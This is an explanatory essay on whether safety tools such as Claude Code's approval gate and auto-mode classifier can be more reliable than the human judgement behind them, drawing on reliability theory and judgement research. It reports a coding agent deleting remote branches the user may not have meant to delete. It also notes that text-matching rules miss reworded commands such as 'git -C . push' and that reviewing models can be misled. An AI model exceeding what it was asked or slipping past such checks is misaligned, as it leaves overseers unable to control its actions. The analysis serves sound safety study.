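# Can a safety tool be more reliable than the human judgement that governs it?

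## What a governance-dependent safety tool is and where human judgement enters it

A governance-dependent safety tool is a safety mechanism whose effect depends on human decisions about its rules, limits, exceptions or use. Examples include an approval gate that holds a risky command until someone agrees to it, a monitor that raises an alarm above a chosen level, and a maintenance lock that a supervisor can release. Another is a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which an AI developer has committed to adding safeguards. A motorway crash barrier is not governance-dependent, because once built it works without further human decisions. Aviation, rail, nuclear power, medicine and web security all rely on governance-dependent tools.

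### One command through an approval gate

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can put those commands through an approval gate before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's incident log in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of code, and developers keep some on their own machines and others on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match some of them, and issued a command to delete the matches. The user may have meant only the local copies.

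People had written rules for that command long before it arrived. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, Claude Code checks a command against deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. Some rules ship with the product, and administrators and developers add their own. The rules match the text of a command. Developers can delete a branch on a server with a form of "git push", so a rule against commands that begin with "git push" would block that deletion, but not the same deletion written as "git -C . push". The person who wrote the rule decided, perhaps without noticing, which wordings it covers.

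In auto mode, commands that these rules leave open go to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks them. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to allow a command. Anthropic wrote the classifier's criteria in prose, and customers can add to them. "Hard deny" rules block unconditionally. "Soft deny" rules block unless an exception applies or the user has asked for exactly that action. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise overwriting a branch's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. By that standard, the user in the incident had not authorised the deletion.

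Anthropic also had to decide how cautious the classifier should be. It works in two passes, a quick one with instructions to err towards blocking and a slower one that re-examines whatever the quick one flagged. In tests that Anthropic ran before auto mode became the default, the quick pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless commands in a sample of 10,000, and the two passes together blocked 0.4%. Anthropic accepted that adding the second pass would also let through more commands that went beyond what the user wanted, from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real examples.

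In manual mode, the developer then decides whether the command runs. A prompt shows the command and offers a yes, a yes with "don't ask again", a no, and sometimes a yes that also switches to auto mode. In auto mode, the classifier approves or blocks the command instead, but the gate returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. New sessions on several subscription plans have started in auto mode since 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

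The gate can also log its decisions. Each entry records whether the action was accepted or rejected and the source of that decision, such as a person's one-time approval. Automatic decisions share one label, whether they came from project settings, personal rules, company policy or the active mode, and Anthropic notes that the entry does not show which of them matched. The entry omits the command's text unless someone has turned that detail on. An investigator looking into the lost branches might therefore learn only that some setting allowed some shell command at a certain time.

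An administrator can disable auto mode for a whole organisation. A developer can choose a mode that skips all the prompts, unless an administrator has forbidden that mode.

| Point in the command's path | Who decides | Kind of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules and the classifier's criteria | Anthropic, administrators, developers | Rule-setting |
| Trading missed dangers against needless blocks | Anthropic | Rule-setting |
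| Classifying the command | Nobody at that moment; the model applies the criteria | None |
| Approving or refusing | Developer | Operating |
| Choosing "don't ask again" | Developer | Operating, with the effect of rule-setting |
| Choosing what the log keeps | Administrator or developer | Rule-setting |
| Changing the mode or disabling the gate | Developer or administrator | Operating |

### Rule-setting judgement and operating judgement

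Rule-setting judgement covers the decisions people make in advance about what the tool should allow, block or record. Operating judgement covers the decisions they make case by case while the tool runs, such as approving, overriding or disabling. A preventive tool needs at least one of the two because, as Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, it can stop an action only if someone has defined beforehand what is off limits or is there to judge at the time. The less complete the definition, the more the tool depends on the person present. A system with an approver still lacks operating judgement if that person has no real room to decide otherwise, and Manheim and Homewood warn that some systems include a person only as a formality in this way.

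The line between the two kinds is easy to cross. A developer who picks "don't ask again" for a shell command is answering one prompt, perhaps in a hurry, but Claude Code saves the answer as a rule for future sessions in that code repository. An exception a developer adds to the classifier's criteria can override a soft deny the organisation added. A customer who writes a list of soft denies but leaves out the keyword "$defaults" discards every built-in rule on that list, including those against force-pushes and production deployments. Anthropic documents both effects and offers administrators a separate deny list that no user setting can override.

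OpenAI (2026) runs its own coding agent, Codex, with similar controls: a sandbox (a bounded area of files and network connections in which the agent may act freely), approvals for anything outside it, written rules and logs. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* separates requirements, which users cannot override, from defaults, which they can change during a session. According to OpenAI's documentation, a setting also determines whether a person or a reviewing model answers approval prompts.

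### What counts as reliable

Reliability is the probability of a correct result on a stated task under stated conditions. A gate can fail either by letting a harmful action through (a miss) or by stopping a harmless one (a false block). The same terms apply to a person who approves or refuses actions.

The stated task matters a great deal, because harmful commands are rare. Let *h* be the share of commands that are harmful, *m* the miss rate among those, and *f* the false-block rate among the rest. The overall share of correct results is

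1 − (*h* × *m* + (1 − *h*) × *f*).

By Anthropic's figures, the gate misses 17% of harmful commands and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. If, for illustration, one command in a thousand is harmful, the gate is right 99.58% of the time. A gate that allowed every command would be right 99.9% of the time but would stop no harmful ones. Calling one judge "more reliable" than another therefore means little without specifying which errors count and how heavily.

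Prevention means stopping a harmful action before it takes effect. Auditability means that someone else can later reconstruct and examine a decision. A tool can provide one without the other. A gate may block a branch deletion without recording why, or allow it and keep a complete record of the reasons.

Several kinds of judgement are unverifiable, meaning that their correctness cannot be established from outcomes in time to be useful. If the developer refuses the deletion, the branches stay, and nothing ever reveals whether anyone needed them. If the developer approves it, a colleague may discover the loss months later or never.

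### Four jobs that one tool can do

When the developer selects "no" and the command does not run, the gate is carrying out a human decision. A saved rule does the same for a decision that somebody made last month. Reliability here means carrying out the decision faithfully, so that a refused command does not run.

A safety tool can also block some actions whatever the person at the keyboard decides. Administrators' deny rules do this, and so does Claude Code's built-in hard deny against sending code or secrets to outside destinations, which a developer can get round only by leaving auto mode or running the command by hand. According to OpenAI, the reviewing model in Codex can refuse an action again even after a user explicitly overrides it, if the policy does not let users authorise that class of action. These blocks still depend on human judgement, but the judgement of the person who set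 the rules prevails over that of the person using the tool.

The classifier's main job is to independently check an action that the agent has already chosen. Its independence depends on what the two share. Claude Code's agent and classifier both read the project's file of standing instructions, so an instruction such as "never force push" affects both, and a mistaken instruction would too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or mistaken assumption defeats several safeguards at once.

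The remaining job is to record what the agent does. A log doesn't stop an action as it happens, but OpenAI calls control "only half the job". An ordinary security alert shows only that an agent did something, so OpenAI's security staff use Codex logs to work out why.

### The ceiling claim and the case against it

The ceiling claim is that a governance-dependent tool can never be more reliable than the judgement behind it. In its strongest form, the claim covers even a perfectly built tool. If the gate applies its rules without error, it still blocks only what the rule-writers thought to forbid, minus whatever they or others exempted, and only while people leave it on. A danger that nobody foresaw gets through. Defects can only reduce what the gate blocks. A second tool to monitor the first would also need rules written by people.

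The claim applies even to the measurements. Anthropic's 52 test commands got into the test set because an employee had refused them or someone or something flagged them afterwards, so the set could not include a harmful command that went unrecognised. The 17% miss rate therefore measures how often the tool disagreed with a verdict that people at Anthropic had accepted.

The nearest scholarly support comes from software delivery. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) examines AI agents in the automated pipelines that build, test and release code. It distinguishes acting within a pipeline, such as by proposing a patch, from changing the pipeline's own policies and approval gates, and it reports no system that lets an agent change those controls without human approval. Safety in these systems came mainly from the surrounding permissions and reviews, which the paper calls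 "an unexamined single point of trust". Its examples are a selection, drawn partly from vendors' documentation. They support the claim that safety depends on governance, but don't establish that governance also sets an upper limit on it.

*Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, presents a popular version of the claim. It cites a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool about 2% of the time and were right in nearly nine of ten disagreements. The nine-in-ten figure covers only disagreements, so it leaves out any error that the radiologist and the tool shared. The article concedes that a polished machine answer can mislead experts as well as novices.

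The opposing view starts from the fact that people build such tools because people are unreliable. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a speedometer, which measures speed better than a driver can judge it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports that users at approval gates approve commands they do not understand, and that a sizable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python", which is close to allowing anything. Its remedy is a separate reviewing model with one narrow task. The model correctly refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped, though the researchers also found ways to mislead it and do not expect guarantees from this class of system. Anthropic, which like OpenAI was measuring its own product, reports that its classifier blocked 89% of planted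 dangerous commands, while paid testers caught 13.6%.

### More reliable than whom?

These two positions often concern different people. "More reliable than the human" can mean more reliable than the person approving the case. That comparison is fairly easy to run by giving the tool and the person the same commands, with known right answers, and counting how many each gets right. Anthropic's planted commands are a test of this sort. The result depends on the approver. Anthropic's earlier account called the classifier arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and a large improvement for anyone who had switched the prompts off.

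"More reliable" can also mean more reliable than the person who wrote the rule. Testing this requires knowing what the author would have answered in each case. The rule gives the same answer on the thousandth command as on the first, while its author might not. But the rule does not match "git -C . push", which the author would recognise at a glance as a push. The comparison is even harder for a classifier that works from prose, because it also judges commands the author never imagined. When it judges one of these well, defenders of the ceiling claim will credit the author's intention, and opponents will credit the tool.

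The widest comparison is between the tool and the whole organisation, including the people who write the rules, approve actions, administer the tool, read the logs and repair the damage. But the tool is itself part of that organisation. Manheim and Homewood make a similar point about a production line with human quality control, which a manager can describe as two systems or as one. It therefore makes more sense to compare the organisation with the tool to the same organisation without it, and the result can differ from that of comparing the tool with the approver. If the classifier would block the branch deletion and the developer would approve it, the classifier is the better judge of that command. That is still true if an administrator switched auto mode off the week before, but the branches are deleted anyway.

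## How errors in the tool and errors in judgement combine

A developer who reviews an agent's commands will let some of the harmful ones through, say one in ten. Whether a safety tool can improve on that rate depends first on what the tool does with the developer's decision.

### When the tool only carries out a decision

Let p_judge be the probability that the person decides correctly, and p_tool the probability that the tool carries out the decision. A correct result needs both, so

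P(correct) = p_judge × p_tool.

Engineers call this a series arrangement, after an electrical circuit in which the current has to pass through every part. Because p_tool is at most 1, the product is at most p_judge, so the ceiling claim holds for this job. If a developer refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful commands and the gate enforces 99% of refusals, the gate stops 891 commands and 109 run, nine more than the developer approved. With a flawless gate, the 100 approved commands would still run.

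A malfunction can occasionally cancel out a bad decision, for instance if the gate jams on a command that the developer should have refused. This adds (1 − p_judge) × (1 − p_tool) to the probability of a correct result, which here amounts to one of the thousand commands. Random malfunctions help on balance only if the person is wrong more often than right.

### When the tool checks for itself

Now let the tool examine each command separately, and let either party stop it. A harmful command runs only if both miss it. Writing q_judge and q_tool for the two miss rates,

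P(miss) = q_judge × q_tool.

The developer and the tool check in parallel, so a harmful command gets through only if both miss it. If the developer misses 10% of harmful commands and the tool independently misses 1%, one in a thousand gets through, compared with one in ten for the developer alone. The claim that human judgement sets a ceiling on reliability therefore fails here, at least when applied to the person approving the case.

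In the formula, q_tool must be the tool's miss rate on harmful commands that the developer has already missed, which may differ from its miss rate on harmful commands in general. A tool that misses 1% overall misses ten commands in the thousand. All, some or none of those ten may be among the hundred that the developer also misses, so from the two separate miss rates we can conclude only that between zero and ten harmful commands run. Finding the actual number requires measuring how far a person's misses overlap with a classifier's. Even ten is far better than a hundred. A check that can only stop actions cannot increase the number of misses, provided that the developer goes on reviewing as carefully as before.

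### The floor set by shared errors

Sometimes the developer and the tool miss a command for the same reason. Suppose that both rely on a list of test servers, and that the list wrongly includes a server holding customers' data. A command to wipe that server looks harmless to both. Let *s* be the share of harmful commands that get past both because of a common cause like this one, and let q_judge and q_tool now describe the remaining commands. Then

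P(miss) = *s* + (1 − *s*) × q_judge × q_tool.

When *s* is zero, the result is 0.001, as before. When *s* is 0.005, it is 0.005995, or about six harmful commands in a thousand.

| Arrangement | Harmful commands that run, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Developer alone, no shared error | 100 |
| Tool only carries out the developer's decisions | 109 |
| Tool checks independently, *s* = 0 | 1 |
| Tool checks, *s* = 0.005 | 6 |
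| Same, but the tool has no errors of its own | 5 |
| Tool checks as before, *s* halved to 0.0025 | 3.5 |

Five of those six failures come from the shared error, and neither improving the tool nor adding a third reviewer who uses the same list would remove them. Halving the shared error would prevent more failures than perfecting the tool, so in this example the organisation should spend its next hour correcting the list. The ceiling claim is therefore true only in a limited sense. A tool can be much more reliable than the person who works with it, but its failure rate can't fall below the rate caused by mistakes in a rule they both rely on.

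Common-cause failures also affect physical systems. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses self-driving cars in which a separate safety system checks the main system's planned movements. In some proposals, both systems use the same computer model of the surroundings. If the car's perception software fails to detect a pedestrian, the pedestrian is missing from that model, so the safety system won't flag a movement that would hit them. Separate sensors or perception software for the safety system would reduce the shared error, but Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that engineers could manage two differing models of the road without false alarms.

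### The price in false blocks

When either party may stop an action, the developer's needless refusals and the tool's add up. If their false-block rates are f_judge and f_tool, and their errors are independent,

P(false block) = 1 − (1 − f_judge) × (1 − f_tool).

If the developer refuses 2% of harmless commands and the tool blocks 0.4%, the rate Anthropic measured for its classifier, together they stop about 2.4%. In 100,000 commands of which 100 are harmful, adding the tool prevents about ten more harmful commands and causes about 390 more false blocks, or roughly forty for each extra harmful command stopped. That is a good trade if a false block wastes a minute and a missed command destroys a database, but a bad one if the harm is easy to undo.

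An organisation could instead stop a command only when both parties object. It would then wrongly block only eight in every 100,000 harmless commands. But 10.9% of harmful commands would run, because a mistake by either party would let them through.

False blocks matter less where stopping is safe. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes a Swedish railway system around Gothenburg that ran two separately written control programs. If their results differed, the signals turned red. Delaying a train is much less serious than letting two trains onto the same section of track, which may be a disaster. Nuclear plants have a harder choice, because an emergency shutdown is disruptive and costly. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, such plants usually place a limitation system between the ordinary controls and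 the shutdown system. It brings the plant back within safe limits early, so the shutdown system seldom has to act.

### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Majority voting can reduce both misses and false blocks. Suppose three independent reviewers each miss 10% of harmful commands and block 2% of harmless ones. If any one of them can stop a command, the group misses 0.1% of harmful commands but blocks 5.9% of harmless ones. If at least two must agree to stop it, the group misses 2.8% and falsely blocks 0.12%, both lower than a single reviewer's rates.

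The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general result in 1785. His jury theorem applies to a group choosing by majority vote between two answers, one of which is right. It assumes that each member has the same probability of being right and that their errors are independent. If that probability is above one half, the majority in an odd-numbered group of three or more is more likely to be right than a single member, and its probability of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. Three people who are each right 60% of the time reach the right answer 64.8% of the time, and 101 such people reach it about 98% of the time. If each member's probability is below one half, the majority is less likely to be right than a single member, and its probability of being right falls toward zero as the group grows. Three people who are each right 40% of the time reach the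 right answer 35.2% of the time.

Condorcet's theorem assumes that the votes are counted correctly. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), John von Neumann dropped that assumption and asked how reliable a machine could be if every component, including those that count votes, sometimes failed. He began with a point close to the ceiling claim. The machine cannot be more reliable than its last component, because that component produces the output.

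Von Neumann's basic component takes three inputs and outputs whatever at least two of them agree on, but it malfunctions with probability ε. If the three inputs should be identical and each is independently wrong with probability η, the output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

He then considered what happens when the outputs pass through many more rounds of voting. If ε is below one sixth and the inputs start out right more often than wrong, the error rate settles at roughly ε + 3ε². For example, components that fail 8% of the time hold the error at about 10%. If ε is one sixth or more, the error rate drifts towards one half, which is no better than a coin toss. Voting can therefore stop errors from accumulating only if the components are reliable enough, and it can't reduce the error rate below that of the last component.

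Von Neumann got past this limit by sending each signal along a large bundle of lines, so that the machine has no single last component. The signal counts as a yes if nearly all the lines are on and as a no if nearly all are off. A few faulty lines then make no difference, and with enough lines the designer can make the error as small as they like. However, this takes an enormous number of components. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, gives the example of a voting component that fails once in 200 operations. Replacing it with 60,000 such components reduces the error to one in 10²⁰.

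In many organisations, one administrator can switch off an approval gate. Adding reviewers will not protect against that administrator's mistakes.

*Reliable circuits using less reliable relays* (Moore and Shannon, 1956) shows how to build a reliable circuit from unreliable relays, which are electrically operated switches, by using enough of them in the right pattern. A relay can wrongly pass current or wrongly stop it, much as a gate can miss a harmful command or block a harmless one. Two relays in series are less likely to pass current wrongly, while connecting them in parallel makes wrongly stopping it less likely. Four relays can reduce both errors if they are wired as two series pairs in parallel. When each relay makes each kind of error 10% of the time, this circuit wrongly passes current about 2% of the time and wrongly stops it 3.6% of the time. The equivalent for people would be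 two pairs of approvers, with a command running if both members of either pair approve.

All of these results assume independent errors. Von Neumann described an alternative in which malfunctions depend on one another as "a good deal more realistic", but used the simpler assumption in his calculations. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that engineers generally accept independence for physical wear, but that the same conclusion does not follow for design mistakes. A wrong rule in a safety tool is a design mistake, and so is a reviewer's misunderstanding of what a command does.

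### Testing the assumption of independence

In N-version programming, separate programmers write several versions of a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output most versions agree on. The reliability engineers expected from this method depended on the versions failing independently, which Knight and Leveson's experiment tested.

Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to examine simulated radar points, evaluate fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson ran the 27 resulting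 programs, nine from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine, on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a software researcher's post on the blog Shape of Code, puts the number expected at about 127 if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% level because their test statistic was 100.51, well above the threshold of 2.33.

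About half of the faults involved two or more programs. In one case, more than one programmer forgot one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. In another, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically sound but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Programs from different universities shared faults. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at two national research centres, made several of the same mistakes as others.

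The result was controversial, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some supporters of N-version programming of misrepresenting their work. They had originally concluded only that a calculation based on independence could overstate the benefit of voting, not that voting was useless. They had tested one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and they said that the result might not extend to other applications.

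In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used five agent systems with 23 models, and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two of these programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Changing the agent or the language often made no difference, and many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

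Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible trio from the 48 programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. A good part of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures. When two members of a trio have the same fault, the third cannot outvote them, as the worst trios show. No trio failed more than 419 times, but at least one in a hundred failed that often, and 419 is also the number of joint failures within each of the three languages.

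### Why separate judges fail on the same cases

Independent work does not guarantee independent errors, because some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee put this into a mathematical model in 1985. For each case *x*, let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on it. A single version fails with probability E[θ], the average over all cases. Two versions written without any contact both fail with probability

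E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability of joint failure if failures were independent, and the variance measures how much the difficulty differs from case to case. Unless every case is equally hard, joint failures are more common than they would be under independence, even if the programmers have no contact and learned from different textbooks.

The same reasoning applies to reviewers. Suppose that 90% of harmful commands are easy to recognise and reviewers miss 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard and reviewers miss 55%. Each reviewer misses 10% overall. If two reviewers work separately, 3.25% of harmful commands get past both, more than three times the 1% that comes from multiplying their averages.

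Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions produced by different methods, for which different cases may be hard. If θ_A and θ_B are the failure probabilities under the two methods, the joint failure rate is

E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It can also be negative, and then the pair misses fewer cases than it would if their errors were independent. The developer in the earlier example misses 5% of easy commands and 55% of hard ones. Suppose a tool that misses 1% overall is added. If it misses 0.5% of the commands the developer finds easy and 5.5% of the hard ones, 3.25 harmful commands in a thousand get past both. If it misses 1.1% of the easy ones and 0.1% of the hard ones, only about 0.55 in a thousand do. A test that reports only average accuracy would not distinguish these two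 tools, even though nearly six times as many harmful commands get past both the developer and the tool in the first case.

This gives designers a reason to choose a check that works differently from the person it supports. A second reader of the same command has much the same blind spots, while a program that tries the command on a copy of the files and counts what disappears may have different ones. But Ron and colleagues found that changing the programming language, the agent and the model did not remove the correlation, so differences in design are weak evidence that errors will be independent.

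Strong claims about independence are also hard to prove. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to claim that two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands will fail together only once in 100 million. They still expect combinations of differing systems to be more reliable than single ones in general, but it is hard to show how much more reliable a particular combination is.

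### Two-person approval

Many organisations require two people to approve a dangerous action. If each misses 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. As with the reviewers above, hard cases can push that figure to 3% or more. People also behave differently when they know somebody else is checking.

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons organisations, raised three problems with proposals to protect nuclear sites by adding guards. People who know that others are on duty may feel less responsible and pay less attention, which he called social shirking. Extra safeguards can also introduce new ways for the whole system to fail, since any added guard might be a thief's accomplice. And an organisation that feels safer may take greater risks.

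Shirking can cancel the benefit of a second approver. If one careful person misses 10% of problems, two people whose errors are independent do worse than that once each misses more than about 32%, because 0.32 × 0.32 is just over 0.1. If the first person stays careful but the second simply signs whatever the first has approved four times in five, and checks properly the rest of the time, the pair misses 8.2%, which is only slightly better than one careful person alone.

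A person who works alongside a tool can also shirk. Suppose the tool misses 1% and the developer, reassured by it, stops looking. The combined miss rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, which is still much better than the developer's original 10%. But Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of commands in its set of real examples, so a developer who used to miss 10% of such commands and now leaves everything to a similar tool would miss more than before.

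Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act contains a two-person check for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that pick out a face in a crowd. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, an organisation using such a system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

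Requiring two people to check a match "separately" solves part of the problem, since a second person who merely endorses the first one's conclusion has not verified anything. It helps less in hard cases, where both people may see the same blurred image beside the same suggested match, and a close resemblance can mislead both. Each may also assume that the system would not have suggested a poor match. A stricter procedure might give the second person several faces to compare without saying which one the system chose.

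### How much credit a human response earns

Process safety specialists, who work to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants, have to quantify the reliability of human judgement when they decide whether a plant has enough safeguards. In layer of protection analysis, they estimate how often the initial fault in one accident scenario occurs, then multiply that frequency by the probability that each independent safeguard fails when needed.

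Suppose that a fault which could overfill a tank occurs once in ten years. An alarm tells an operator to close a valve, and an automatic shutoff acts if the level keeps rising. Analysts usually credit an operator's response to an alarm with a tenfold reduction in risk, meaning that they assume it fails one time in ten. If the shutoff fails one time in a hundred, the estimated frequency of an overfill is

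0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year,

or once in 10,000 years.

The operator earns even this credit only if the alarm is clear, the operator knows what to do, and there is enough time to do it. Practitioners reserve larger credits for unusual cases, such as an operator who has many hours to respond and several separate indications of the problem. Each safeguard must also be independent of the initial fault and of the other safeguards. If the alarm and the shutoff rely on the same level sensor, the analyst cannot count both in full. Counting only the shutoff raises the estimate to once in 1,000 years. Operators do not normally earn credit for noticing their own mistake if it began the sequence. These rules account for *s* only roughly, since practitioners simply do not multiply the failure probabilities when they suspect a shared error.

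The tenfold credit is a planning convention for trained operators and does not apply to just anyone asked for approval. Anthropic's paid testers missed about 86% of the planted dangerous commands, and at that rate a human approver reduces the risk by a factor of about 1.16. Even if the testers' misses were independent of the classifier's, the two together would miss about 9.5%, compared with 11% for the classifier alone.

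## Turning human judgement into rules a machine can apply

If people miss most dangerous commands when they review them one at a time, an organisation might instead work out how its best reviewer decides, write that down as a rule, and have a machine apply it. Psychologists began reporting in the 1960s that such a rule can predict slightly better than the person it imitates, because people do not apply their own policies consistently. This is evidence against the ceiling claim, which implies that the rule could do no better than the reviewer.

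### The lens model equation

Suppose a developer gives each command a risk score after looking at a few facts, such as how many files it touches, whether a backup exists and whether the server holds customers' data. Psychologists call these facts cues. The lens model, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, compares how the cues relate to the developer's scores with how they relate to the damage the commands really do. Its central equation is

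r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²).

Every term is a correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when they have no linear relation, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.

- r_a, or achievement, is the correlation between the developer's scores and the actual damage.
- R_e, or predictability, measures how closely the best weighted sum of the cues tracks the damage. A weighted sum multiplies each cue by a fixed number and adds up the results.
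- R_s, or consistency, measures how closely a weighted sum of the cues can track the developer's scores.
- G, or matching, is the correlation between the predictions of those two weighted sums. It is high when the developer gives the cues roughly the right weights.
- C is the correlation between the parts of the damage and of the scores that the weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive when the developer knows something useful that the sums leave out, such as a telling combination of cues or a fact that is not among them.

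A weighted sum fitted to the developer's own scores can score new commands in the developer's place. Researchers who study judgement call this bootstrapping. It doesn't require knowing what damage any command did. The formula always gives the same score to the same set of cues, so its R_s is 1, the second half of the equation is zero, and its correlation with the damage is G × R_e.

If G = 0.9, R_e = R_s = 0.7 and C = 0, the developer's correlation with the damage is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.44, and the formula's is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The formula has the same weights as the developer and no extra information, so the whole gain comes from removing inconsistency. To match the formula, the developer would need a C of about 0.37, which means having a good deal of useful knowledge that the formula lacks.

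A correlation can be converted into a probability of being right under simplifying assumptions. If the scores and the damage both follow bell curves, half of the commands count as dangerous, and the developer flags the half that look riskier, then the developer classifies 64.5% of commands correctly and the formula classifies 71.7% correctly.

### Twenty-nine clinicians and their models

The argument over clinical versus statistical prediction began in earnest in 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published a review of 20 studies. He concluded that formulas led to better decisions than people did, as Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) recount in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*. A later review of 136 studies in medicine and psychology found that formulas typically equalled or beat human predictions, though people did better in some cases. An organisation needs a record of past outcomes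 to build the best formula for such a task. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether a formula could improve on a clinician's judgement without such a record.

Goldberg used material Meehl had collected from 861 psychiatric patients at seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, and a profile of 11 scores from a questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated every profile from least to most psychotic. Meehl had picked this task because clinicians believed the diagnosis depended on the pattern of the whole profile, so adding up separate scores should work badly. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each psychologist's ratings, then compared both the sums and the ratings with the diagnoses.

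| Source of the rating | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best weighted sum, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | 0.43 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Average rating of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
| Model of that average rating | 0.33 |
| Typical model of a clinician | 0.31 |
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |

Twenty-five of the 29 models beat the clinicians they were based on, and no clinician beat their own model by much. The result also held on new cases. When Goldberg built each model from a seventh of the profiles and tested it on the rest, the model won 79% of the comparisons. When he built it from only a tenth, it won 72%.

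The improvement for the typical clinician was small, from 0.28 to 0.31, because a loss offset much of the gain from consistency. On average, G in the equation was 0.68, R_e 0.46, R_s 0.77 and C 0.08. Perfect consistency added about 0.07 to the correlation. But the clinicians had picked up something that a weighted sum of the scales could not express, and discarding it lowered the correlation by between 0.04 and 0.05.

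Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than modelling a typical one, and a model of that average did slightly worse than the average itself. One clinician's lapses tend to cancel out another's, so the average was already fairly consistent and a formula could improve it little. However, averaging requires all 29 to rate every patient, while a model needs their ratings only once.

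### How often the model wins

Goldberg's result comes from one task. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) covers 259 tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgements. The average correlation with the outcome was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for their models. However, most of these tasks were laboratory exercises, many with only two or three cues. Karelaia and Hogarth also calculated the models' scores from the equation, and they acknowledge that only a trial on new cases can properly test such a model.

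The model's advantage was larger when the outcome was more predictable and the judges were less consistent. It was smaller when judges had more expertise, when they had a chance to learn the task, when the cues overlapped, and when they had to find the cues themselves instead of reading them off a sheet. By that pattern, a formula is a better replacement for a hurried developer who answers similar prompts all day than for an investigator who opens the files and asks colleagues what they are for.

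Kaufmann and Wittmann restricted their analysis to 52 tasks that resembled real decisions and gave the judges no feedback. The model's average advantage in correlation was 0.07 overall, 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts. The 95% confidence interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10, so these studies do not firmly establish that a model beats the expert it copies.

They count the model as ahead in 42 of the 52 tasks, but the results they list for each task, rounded to two decimal places, show 35 wins, six ties and 11 losses. The model lost clearly to both the clinicians and the students who estimated IQ from summaries of inkblot tests. It lost by less to general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant, managers predicting which life insurance salesmen would succeed, and polygraph interpreters looking for thieves. Four of the ties came from a study of temperature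 and rainfall forecasts. The equation predicts a tie for someone who is already very consistent and whose knowledge fits a weighted sum.

### What the formula copies and what it leaves out

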